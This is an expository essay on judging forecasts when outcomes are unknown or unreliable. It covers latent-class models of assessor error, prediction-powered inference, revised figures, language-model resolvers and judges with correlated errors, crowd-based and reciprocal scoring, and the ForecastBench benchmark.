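Three pairs of assessors give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose Ada and Ben agree on 81.5% of districts, Ada and Cleo on 72.5%, and Ben and Cleo on 67.5%. The left-hand sides are then 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. For Ada,

$$(2t - 1)^2 = \frac{0.63 \times 0.45}{0.35} = 0.81,$$

so $2t - 1 = 0.9$ and she is right 95% of the time. The same steps give 85% for Ben and 75% for Cleo. The equations would fit equally well if all three were wrong that often, so the evaluator also has to assume that they do better than guessing.

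*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a general method that allows more than two categories and different rates for different kinds of error. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, where several doctors may take the same patient's history. The calculation can start from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and estimate each assessor's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability of each answer in each case, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because the true class of each case is hidden.

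The model's estimate can differ from the majority vote. In Passonneau and Carpenter's example, recast here as a famine assessment, 20% of districts are in crisis. One assessor reports a crisis in 75% of the districts that have one and 40% of those that don't. The corresponding rates are 65% and 30% for a second assessor, and 90% and 20% for a third. If only the third reports "no crisis" in a district, a majority vote would record a crisis, but the probability of one under the model is 11%. The probability is low because crises are uncommon, the two assessors who reported one raise many false alarms, and the third would probably have reported a real crisis.

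Two assessors are enough if they have both covered two groups of cases, and the condition is more common in one group. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
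| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Once a group's size is fixed, three of its four counts can still vary, so two groups supply six numbers. There are also six unknowns: a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for each test, and the share of infected people in each group. Roughly, disagreements between the tests in the school district, where few people were infected, reveal false alarms, and those in the sanatorium reveal misses. Hui and Walter estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, while the Tine test missed 3.1% and had a false-alarm rate of 1.6%.

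They could partly check this. Earlier researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of cases. The match is close, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study that supplied half of the data. Because they all had tuberculosis, their results also can't be used to check the rate of false alarms.

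*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three requirements for the method. The condition must be more common in one group than in the other, each test must have the same error rates in both groups, and the tests' errors must be independent given the truth. If FEWS NET and the IPC were the two tests, and peaceful and war-torn countries were the two groups, the last two requirements would probably not be met. The IPC's apparent undercounting is worst where the evidence conflicts, so its miss rate is unlikely to be the same in both groups. The two systems also share surveys, so their errors are probably not independent.

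### When assessors share their mistakes

If two tests miss the same patients, Hui and Walter's method counts most of those patients as healthy because they test negative on both. Both tests then look more accurate than they are. Analysts cannot detect this error from the data, because the method uses all six numbers to estimate its six unknowns, leaving none to test the assumption that the tests err independently.

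Shared mistakes can also lower the estimated accuracy of an assessor who doesn't make them. Suppose Ben and Cleo start using the same flawed survey. They are no more accurate than before, but they now agree on 80% of districts instead of 67.5%. The equations give estimated accuracies of 84% for Ada, 96% for Ben and 83% for Cleo. Ada's actual accuracy is still 95%, but she now looks worse than Ben because she disagrees with two people who agree with each other.

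Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with results for 500 people on four similar blood tests that tended to miss the same infected people and a laboratory culture with independent errors. A model that wrongly assumed that all five tests erred independently underestimated how often the culture correctly cleared healthy people. Its 95% intervals for that rate contained the true value in only 8.3% of the data sets, compared with 96.9% for a model that allowed the blood tests' errors to be related.

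Treating the culture as perfect was worse still. The intervals for its error rates then never contained the truth, and the blood tests' false-positive rates were overestimated by 10 to 20 percentage points. Calling later assessments "ground truth" is the same mistake. An evaluator with several assessors is therefore better off with an imperfect latent-class model than with none, but she should allow for dependence wherever she suspects it. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide which are likely to be related. For famine assessments, that means asking which surveys each assessor used and whose meetings they attended.

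### Checking a random sample thoroughly

The evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions if she can establish the truth, or something much closer to it, for a few districts. Suppose assessors have estimated the share of people in crisis in 2,100 districts. She picks 100 at random and pays for a careful survey in each. In the other 2,000, the assessments average 18%. In the 100 surveyed districts, the assessments average 19% but the surveys average 23%, so the assessments were 4 points too low on average. The corrected estimate is $18 + 4 = 22\%$.

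Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this correction for data sets that contain many machine-learning predictions and a few trusted measurements. For an average, survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator. With $A$ for an assessment, $Y$ for a verified value, $N$ unchecked cases and $n$ checked ones, it is

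$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(A_j - Y_j),$$

and its 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{A-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_A}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_{A-Y}$ is the standard deviation of the assessors' errors and $\sigma_A$ that of the assessments. Say these are 8 and 15 points, and that the true shares have a standard deviation of 16:

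| Evidence used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 assessments alone | 18% | 17.3% to 18.7% |
| 100 surveys alone | 23% | 19.9% to 26.1% |
| Both | 22% | 20.3% to 23.7% |

The assessments alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. Surveys alone would have to cover about 340 districts to be as precise as the combined estimate.

Bad assessments widen the combined interval but don't invalidate it. If the assessors' errors had a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would extend 4 points either way, and the evaluator would have done better using the 100 surveys alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) removes this drawback by using the data to set how much weight the assessments get, from none to full.

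The same correction works on scores. Suppose B beats A by 12 points of average squared error when both forecasters are scored against the assessments for the 2,000 unchecked districts. In the 100 checked districts, B leads by 10 points when scored against the assessments, but A leads by 15 when scored against the surveys. The assessments therefore overstate B's performance relative to A's by 25 points. Subtracting 25 from B's 12-point lead puts A ahead by 13.

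An evaluator can also use a verified sample to estimate the assessor's false-alarm and miss rates, which she needs to correct individual scores. But 100 random districts may include only ten in crisis. If the assessor missed three of those, his miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The evaluator can pick more districts where she suspects a crisis, as long as she knows each district's chance of being picked and weights the results accordingly.

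The surveyed districts must be representative of the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also states that the method is valid only if the predictions were made independently of the data used in the analysis. If assessors saw the surveys before finishing their assessments, or took more care in districts they knew someone would check, their errors will be smaller in those districts than elsewhere and the correction will be too weak. If people exaggerate their hunger in the hope of aid, even a careful survey will record the exaggeration, and the corrected figure will be biased too.

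### Revised figures

Some assessors later correct their own work. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) within weeks and revise it over months or years as tax records and fuller surveys come in. The avalanche warning service likewise raised the danger level near Davos after the sky had cleared. Researchers have also revised published estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete.

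Economists distinguish two reasons for a revision. The first figure may have contained random measurement error, or noise, which the revision removes. Or it may have been a sensible estimate from the information available, and the revision adds news. The two leave opposite traces in the record:

| | Revision removes noise | Revision adds news |
|---|---|---|
| High first figures | Tend to come down | Are as likely to rise as to fall |
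| High final figures | Show no tendency to have risen | Tend to have risen |
| Figures that vary more | First | Final |

To test for noise, the evaluator regresses the revision (the final figure minus the first) on the first figure. If revisions only add news, the slope should be zero, because otherwise the agency could have predicted its own revision and published a better figure at the start. Suppose true growth has a standard deviation of 2 points and the first figure adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The slope is then $-1/(4+1) = -0.2$, so a first figure 5 points above average will, on average, be revised down by 1 point. To test for news, the evaluator regresses the revision on the final figure. That slope should be zero if revisions only remove noise. Real revisions often do both, so both slopes can differ from zero. If the average revision isn't zero, the first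 figures are biased.

Noise that is unrelated to the forecasts doesn't change the average ranking by squared error, so if revisions only remove such noise, first figures will do, given enough quarters. News is more troublesome, because a forecaster may have foreseen it. Suppose one forecaster predicts growth of 1.2% and another 1.9%. The first figure is 1.0% and the final one 2.0%:

| Forecast | Squared error, first figure | Squared error, final figure |
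|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1.9% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

One quarter proves little, but the pattern could repeat. Forecasters who study the monthly data behind the agency's first estimate will tend to score best against that estimate, while those who understand the small firms missing from the early data will tend to score best against the final figure.

Final figures are usually the better standard, except when an agency has changed what it counts. In 2013, for example, the United States began to count spending on research and development as investment, which raised GDP for past years as well. Forecasts of growth made under the old definition should not get a worse score because of that change. The evaluator should say in advance which release she will use, because choosing afterwards would let her decide which forecast wins.

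### Language models as assessors

Checking what happened takes time, and language models can now do much of it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch had models write 1,499 forecasting questions in the autumn of 2025, mostly about politics, economics and conflict. In January 2026 they had models with internet access "resolve" the questions, or determine their answers. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged every question, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the 131 on which the three disagreed.

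An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. The agents had answered one question "yes" instead of "no", another "no" instead of "yes", and two that should have had no answer because the necessary data were unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The estimate exceeds 4% because they began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, which amounts to adding one error and one correct answer to the count. Resolving by hand took 13 minutes per question on average, or about 22 hours for the sample. All 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

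The sample is too small to show whether the errors are biased towards one answer, but the paper gives a reason to expect that they are. The agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a form, and with obscure events that news sites don't report. For example, the Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. They took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened, and errors of that kind favour forecasters who say "no".

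Gemini 3 Pro, which helped resolve the questions, was also the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Errors shared by its resolutions and its forecasts probably don't explain the lead. A wrong resolution shifts the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on that question by twice the gap between their forecasts. If 2% of the yes-or-no answers were wrong, Gemini's forecasts on those questions would need to have been about 38 percentage points closer to the wrong answer than GPT-5's to produce the whole lead. If 7% were wrong, which is roughly the highest rate consistent with two such errors in 100, 11 points would be enough. Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini ranked first every time they resampled the questions, but resampling doesn't detect errors that the resolver and a forecaster share.

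Adding more models to the panel helps less than one might expect. If $k$ assessors' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent assessors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Dawid and Skene's method could not rescue the panel. It and other ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so on ambiguous sentences some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

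Strong models still tend to make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models are more likely to agree when they are wrong. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent in the 2026 study, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the errors that the judges share, much as FutureSearch's human check did. The set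 should include questions on which the models all agreed, because looking only at disagreements would miss the errors they all make.

### Assessments that nobody made

All these methods measure errors in assessments that exist. The World Bank article *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that 18 of 65 countries and territories had no usable data on acute food insecurity, and describes this as a symptom of a wider decline in monitoring. Coverage was the lowest in a decade. The number of household interviews conducted by the World Food Programme fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could collect new data for the March 2026 assessment. The article estimates that 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis in the 65 countries and territories lived where there were no usable data. That is 13%, which is hard to reconcile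 with its statement that "nearly one in three" people in crisis areas worldwide were outside official monitoring.

The reason for a gap in the assessments matters more than its size. FEWS NET was offline from January to June 2025 because the US government had paused foreign aid, which disrupted the February and June assessments that an evaluator would have used to check earlier projections. The shutdown affected every country at once and was unrelated to how hungry any district was, so the evaluator loses some cases, but the rest still represent the countries covered in that period. A gap can bias the results when fighting or a government keeps surveyors out of particular places. Projections agree with assessments least often where hunger is severe, so the agreement rate rises if those places are missing from the record.

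The evaluator can work out how much difference the missing cases could make. Suppose there are 400 projections, assessors covered 300 of the districts, and 78% of those projections, or 234, agreed with the assessment. If all 100 of the others would have disagreed, the overall rate is $234/400 = 58.5\%$. If all would have agreed, it is $334/400 = 83.5\%$. In general, with a share $m$ unassessed and agreement $r$ among the rest, the overall rate lies between

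$$(1-m)r \quad \text{and} \quad (1-m)r + m.$$

The range is always as wide as the missing share, which is 25 points here. She can narrow it by making an assumption about the missing districts. If they would have agreed at least half the time, but no more often than the other districts, the overall rate is between 71% and 78%.

Missing assessments can affect a comparison between forecasters less than they affect a single forecaster's rate, because an unassessed district matters only if the forecasters disagreed about it. Suppose the rival's projections agreed with 72% of the 300 assessments, 6 points less than the better forecaster's. If the two made the same projection for 80 of the 100 unassessed districts, only the other 20 could change the result. Over all 400 districts, the better forecaster's lead is then between $-0.5$ and 9.5 points. She is probably ahead, but this isn't certain because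 the range extends slightly below zero.

Assessing even a few of the missing districts helps more than refining the assumptions. If a team assessed a random 20 of the 100 and 11 projections agreed with the assessments, the estimated agreement rate for the missing group would be 55%, give or take 22 points. Because that group is a quarter of the total, the overall rate would be about 72%, give or take 5 or 6 points. The 20 have to be chosen at random, because a team that visits only the districts with open roads will again leave out the ones most likely to be in trouble.

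## Using other forecasts as the yardstick

An evaluator may need to score a forecast before anyone has assessed the event, for instance when the forecast concerns the year 2050. She can then compare it with other forecasts, such as the average of a crowd, the median of a skilled panel, or the same forecaster's later forecast. A crowd forecasting today has not seen 2050 either, so the crowd's errors strongly affect the score.

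### Scoring against a crowd

Witkowski and colleagues worked out when a forecaster scored against a proxy still does best by reporting what she believes. Let $\theta$ be the true probability of an event, $\hat\theta$ the proxy and $f$ her forecast. The squared error $(f - \hat\theta)^2$ remains strictly proper, meaning that only the honest forecast gets the best expected score, if and only if the proxy's expected value equals $\theta$ for every value of $\theta$.

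The proof is short. If the proxy has mean $m$ and variance $v$ for a given $\theta$, then

$$E[(f-\hat\theta)^2] = (f-m)^2 + v.$$

The forecaster cannot affect $v$, so her single best report is $m$. This is the honest report when $m=\theta$. Wherever $m$ differs from $\theta$, she can improve her expected score by reporting $m$ instead of $\theta$. Unbiased errors in later assessments cancel out for the same reason.

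A proxy can meet this condition without ever equalling the true probability. If the true probability is 70%, a proxy that is 40% half the time and 100% the other half meets it. The outcome itself, coded 0 or 1, is also an unbiased proxy, since it equals 1 with probability $\theta$, but it is noisy. When $\theta$ is 70%, its variance is 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the proxy in the example. An unbiased crowd forecast could therefore separate good forecasters from bad ones with fewer questions than real outcomes would.

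The difficulty is finding one. Crowd averages are often too cautious, and a coin example from the paper shows why. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both kinds of coin are equally common. Two forecasters each flip it once in private, see heads, and give a 68% chance of heads on the next flip. Their average is also 68%, but someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. Witkowski and colleagues correct for this by pushing the crowd average $\bar f$ away from 50%:

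$$\hat\theta = \frac{\bar f^{\,2}}{\bar f^{\,2}+(1-\bar f)^2}.$$

This turns 70% into 84%. In the coin example, it raises 68% to 82%, which is too high, and if both forecasters had watched the same flip, 68% would have needed no adjustment. The right size of the adjustment depends on how much information the forecasters share. The exponent of 2 came from earlier seasons of the same tournament, whose outcomes were known, but a set of questions about 2050 has no earlier seasons from which to choose an exponent.

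The tournament was the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of world events for the US intelligence community. After cleaning, the 2013–14 data covered 426 forecasters who made 5,728 forecasts on 98 questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next election for chancellor. The researchers took 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common. They scored each pair on up to 30 questions against the adjusted crowd average, then checked whether the forecaster who scored better also did better on 30 other questions scored against real outcomes.

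With 30 questions in each set, the winners matched 65% of the time. When the researchers used real outcomes for both sets, the winners matched only 71% of the time, so even scoring against 30 real outcomes often identifies the wrong forecaster as better. If errors in the two sets are independent, 71% agreement implies that scoring on each set identifies the better forecaster about 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, scoring against the crowd average identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

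Scoring against the crowd average identified the better of two forecasters about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scoring against real outcomes. The paper therefore puts the crowd average at around 89% of what outcomes achieve, but this overstates how well the method works, because a coin toss would pick the better forecaster half the time. Measured from 50%, the crowd average gained 23 percentage points and outcomes gained 32, so the crowd average delivered about 72% of the improvement. With four questions or fewer, it did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because it is less noisy. With more questions it did worse, as one would expect of a slightly biased proxy.

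Crowd scores worked better for a narrower task, predicting which of two forecasters would prove more accurate on the same 30 questions once the outcomes were known. These predictions were right 71% of the time, as often as predictions based on outcomes from 30 other questions. Someone combining forecasts on open questions could reasonably use crowd scores to decide which forecasters to give more weight. But the evidence comes from questions due to close within ten months, and the 210 pairs of forecasters could include as few as 21 people.

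### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some questions never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to make forecasters work hard on such questions. The organisers divide people with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method for forecasts of catastrophes.

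Forecasters who are scored against each other may all settle on an easy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their numbers match. They could all write 0, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three agree on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same number, they have to do it too to win.

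That belief matters, because people who do serious work may reach different numbers. Suppose everyone knows a published estimate of 10 million deaths, and each forecaster's own research deserves as much weight as the published figure. A forecaster whose research points to 20 million should believe 15 million. She should also expect the others' research to average 15 million, and so expect them to believe 12.5 million on average. If she is paid only for matching them, she will say 12.5 million. The others can reason the same way, which lowers the answers further until everyone repeats the published 10 million.

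Karger and colleagues avoid this result in their formal model by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate and care somewhat about the truth for its own sake. In practice, they suggest having large teams share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it. The chances may not be independent, though. All 50 will miss the article if it is in a language that none of them reads.

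The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Each person predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. One group competed for $100 bonuses based on real outcomes. Another competed for the same bonuses based on how close their predictions were to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. In a control group, a lottery decided who got the bonuses.

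The table gives the median person's error in each group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better. (The control group's own figure is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raise its mean.)

| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
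| Scoring on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the error of each person's middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes ($p = 0.40$), and both beat the control group. But the test could have missed a modest difference. The standard errors were about 0.05 in each group, so the true gap could be around 0.15 in either direction, nearly as large as the 0.18 gain over the control group.

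People scored on outcomes did better on the other measure ($p = 0.03$), which also used the low and high ends of each person's range, but this may have little to do with accuracy. The measure adds up the squared distance from the outcome to each of five percentiles, so a forecaster can score better by putting all five close together, even if she is very unsure. People scored on outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two.

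The experiment also benefited because the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were themselves competing for prizes based on real outcomes, an advantage that many real uses would lack. So the experiment shows that people will work hard to predict the answers of a panel that is trying to predict reality. If both teams are paid only to match each other, neither team's pay depends on real outcomes.

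The researchers tried that arrangement in the summer of 2020, with two teams of a dozen proven forecasters. Over two weeks, the teams estimated US deaths from Covid in 2020 and 2021, and how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the totals. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 in 2020.

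Nobody can check that figure, but the forecasts of total deaths can be compared with reported deaths, and they were far too low. For 2020, the median forecast was about 280,000 and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 deaths that year by the end of September. The policy rankings could be right even so, because a forecaster who misjudges the size of an epidemic may still know which measures slow it. Later studies agreed that limits on large gatherings do little, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the most effective single policy.

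Of 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated that the difference between their reports and their beliefs averaged 15%.

### What revisions reveal

A forecaster's own later forecasts can expose mistakes before the outcome is known. Suppose an analyst gives famine a 40% chance today but expects to say 60% next month. She already knows her reason for expecting the change, so she should say 60% now. The economist William Nordhaus made this argument in 1987. If forecasters use their information well, their revisions average zero and can't be predicted from what the forecasters already knew, including their previous revisions.

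To test this, an evaluator can regress each revision on the one before. A positive slope means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction (20%, 30%, 40%, 50%), which suggests that forecasters are absorbing news too slowly. A negative slope suggests that they overreact and then backtrack. The test can also detect a forecaster who ignores the aid that her warnings bring, because her probabilities of crisis will tend to start high and drift down as the aid arrives.

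Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) added a test of how much forecasts move. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement by the sum of her squared revisions. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, let $p$ be today's forecast and $p'$ tomorrow's. Since $E[p'] = p$,

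$$E[(p'-p)^2] = E[p'^2] - p^2 = p(1-p) - E[p'(1-p')].$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty she expects to remove. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole sequence. Here is an example:

| Month | Probability of crisis | Squared revision | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50% | | 0.25 |
| April | 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| May | 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| June | 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Movement adds up to 0.17, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01. The forecaster has changed her mind a lot and is barely more certain than when she started, which looks like overreaction.

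One sequence of forecasts proves little, because movement and uncertainty removed are equal only on average. A forecaster who says 90% and then learns that the event will not happen has moved by 0.81 but removed only 0.09 of uncertainty. If she says 90% about ten events and nine of them happen, she moves by 0.01 on each of the nine and by 0.81 on the other. Her average movement is $(9 \times 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09$, which equals the average uncertainty removed.

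Passing these tests doesn't make a forecaster accurate either. Someone who always forecasts 50% passes them until the outcomes are known, because her forecasts neither change nor become more certain. An analyst who skilfully forecasts the results of an official assessment can also pass, even if the assessment always misses the same hungry villages. The tests can show that a forecaster is wasting her information, but not that the information is good.

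A lot of movement doesn't necessarily mean bad judgment either. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus were less accurate for questions on which they had moved more, though the relationship was weak (0.262). Hard questions could produce that pattern without any overreaction, because questions that start near 50% have more uncertainty to remove and also tend to produce larger errors.

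### ForecastBench and the market price

A later forecast can also take the place of the outcome in a score. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in ForecastBench, a test that regularly gives language models new questions about the future. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where a crowd's forecast is always available. Under the original rule, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), until one of these questions resolved, FRI scored a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast and updated the score every night. Once the question resolved, FRI replaced this with the ordinary Brier score.

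They justify the rule by saying that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. But the rule can also work while the crowd is still uncertain. Suppose the crowd now gives the event probability $c$, that events it gives this probability happen a fraction $c$ of the time, and that the earlier forecast $f$ contains no useful information that the crowd has missed. The expected Brier score of $f$ against the eventual outcome $y$ is then $(f-c)^2 + c(1-c)$. Only the first term depends on $f$, so scoring against the crowd gives the same expected ranking as waiting for the outcome.

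Scoring a forecast against the crowd's forecast gives different numbers from scoring it against the outcome. If the crowd says 50%, a forecast of 50% gets a perfect score of 0 before the question resolves and 0.25 afterwards. A model with more unresolved questions will therefore look better than an equally good model whose questions have mostly resolved, unless the evaluator compares them on the same questions.

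The rule also favours a model that copies the crowd. In one version of ForecastBench, models see the market's crowd forecast from about ten days before their answers are due. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with these forecasts. The model gave exactly the same number as the crowd on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between the two was half a percentage point.

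Suppose the crowd forecasts 40%, one model copies it, and another forecasts 70% after finding evidence that the crowd has missed. A week later the crowd has moved to 45%. The copier's squared error against that new forecast is 0.0025, and the other model's is 0.0625. If the event then happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.09. The crowd's forecast was a poor stand-in for the outcome here because the second model had evidence that the crowd lacked.

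FRI now appears to score market questions only after they resolve. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, describes the benchmark as scoring forecasters when questions resolve. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), analysed the benchmark's code and data in August 2026 and also bases its market scores on resolved questions. This brings the benchmark closer to the "gold standard" described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which is to collect forecasts on open questions and wait for them to resolve.

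The scoring still uses the crowd's forecasts to measure how difficult the questions are. FRI subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's, so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions. The superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024, before many of the current models existed. On the 57 market questions from that round that have resolved, their average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. FRI concluded in July 2026 that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters. That comparison depends on this kind of adjustment because the two groups did not answer the same questions.

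Used this way, the market price is a baseline, as persistence is for famine forecasts, and few forecasters beat it. Dominus tested 527 entries and found 442 significantly worse than the market and none significantly better, after allowing for the number of tests. The test uses the price on the day the answers were due, although the essay describes it as the price that the forecasters were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and slightly more accurate (an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so some entries near the borderline might match the older price.

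FRI's own models give a cleaner comparison because FRI runs them on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus reports these results on the Brier Index, which FRI calculates as $100(1-\sqrt{S})$ from an average Brier score $S$, so always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

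The published index needs care for two more reasons. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) adds the average difficulty of all market questions back into everyone's score and the newer questions were harder. The index can also reward exaggeration, because on a single question it equals $100(1-|p-y|)$, a rescaled absolute distance, which is not a proper score. FRI's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* originally claimed that the index was strictly proper and corrected this in March 2026.

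### Checking forecasts against each other

An evaluator with no outcomes and no crowd forecast can still check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a language model gives a 60% chance that a district will be in crisis in June and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will not. Whether or not the crisis occurs, the two forecasts will have a combined Brier score of $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. Answering 50% to both questions would have guaranteed a better score of 0.50, so the evaluator can tell that the model could have done better before she knows the outcome.

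Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They generated sets of logically related questions and measured each model's inconsistency by how much a trader could earn by betting against its answers. They found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate, as measured by their Brier scores on questions that had resolved.

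This makes consistency a useful early sign of a weak forecaster, but the correlation may exist only because better models are better at both tasks. A model could become perfectly consistent without learning anything about the world, for example by giving 50% to every event and 25% to every combination of two events. ForecastBench originally asked for the chance of two events both happening, such as a US recession and a record high in the stock market, as well as the chance of each alone. An evaluator could check those answers for consistency the day they arrived and for accuracy later.

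### The lone forecaster who is right

The main objection to judging forecasters by other forecasts is that it rewards shared mistakes. The argument runs as follows:

1. While there is no outcome, a forecaster's score depends only on how far she is from the group.
2. People in the group read the same sources and make the same assumptions, so their errors tend to point the same way. Adding more people does not average these errors out.
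3. Someone who avoids the shared error ends up further from the group than someone who makes it.
4. She therefore gets a worse score for a better forecast. If she cares about her score, she will hide her disagreement, and the group will look more united than it is.

Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 30% and the crowd says 10%. One forecaster says 30% and another says 12%. Their squared errors relative to the crowd's forecast are 0.04 and 0.0004, so the second looks a hundred times better. But the first has the better expected Brier score when both are scored against outcomes, 0.210 versus 0.242.

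The argument is sound if the group shares a large enough error, so the dispute is mostly over how often that happens. Defenders of the score can point out that people who disagree with a good crowd are usually wrong. In the Good Judgment data, the forecaster closer to the adjusted crowd average was the better one about 73% of the time. But that figure is an average over ordinary questions, so it offers little reassurance about early warning. A warning is most useful when the crowd has missed the danger, and in those cases the score penalizes the forecaster who saw it.

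Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should choose a panel with an excellent record, so that forecasters have no reason to expect the panel to be biased and adjust their answers to match it. This helps if the panel's skill carries over to the new question. Their own Covid teams were made up of people with excellent records, but nobody could have told from the two teams' agreement on the policies that their forecasts of total deaths were far too low.

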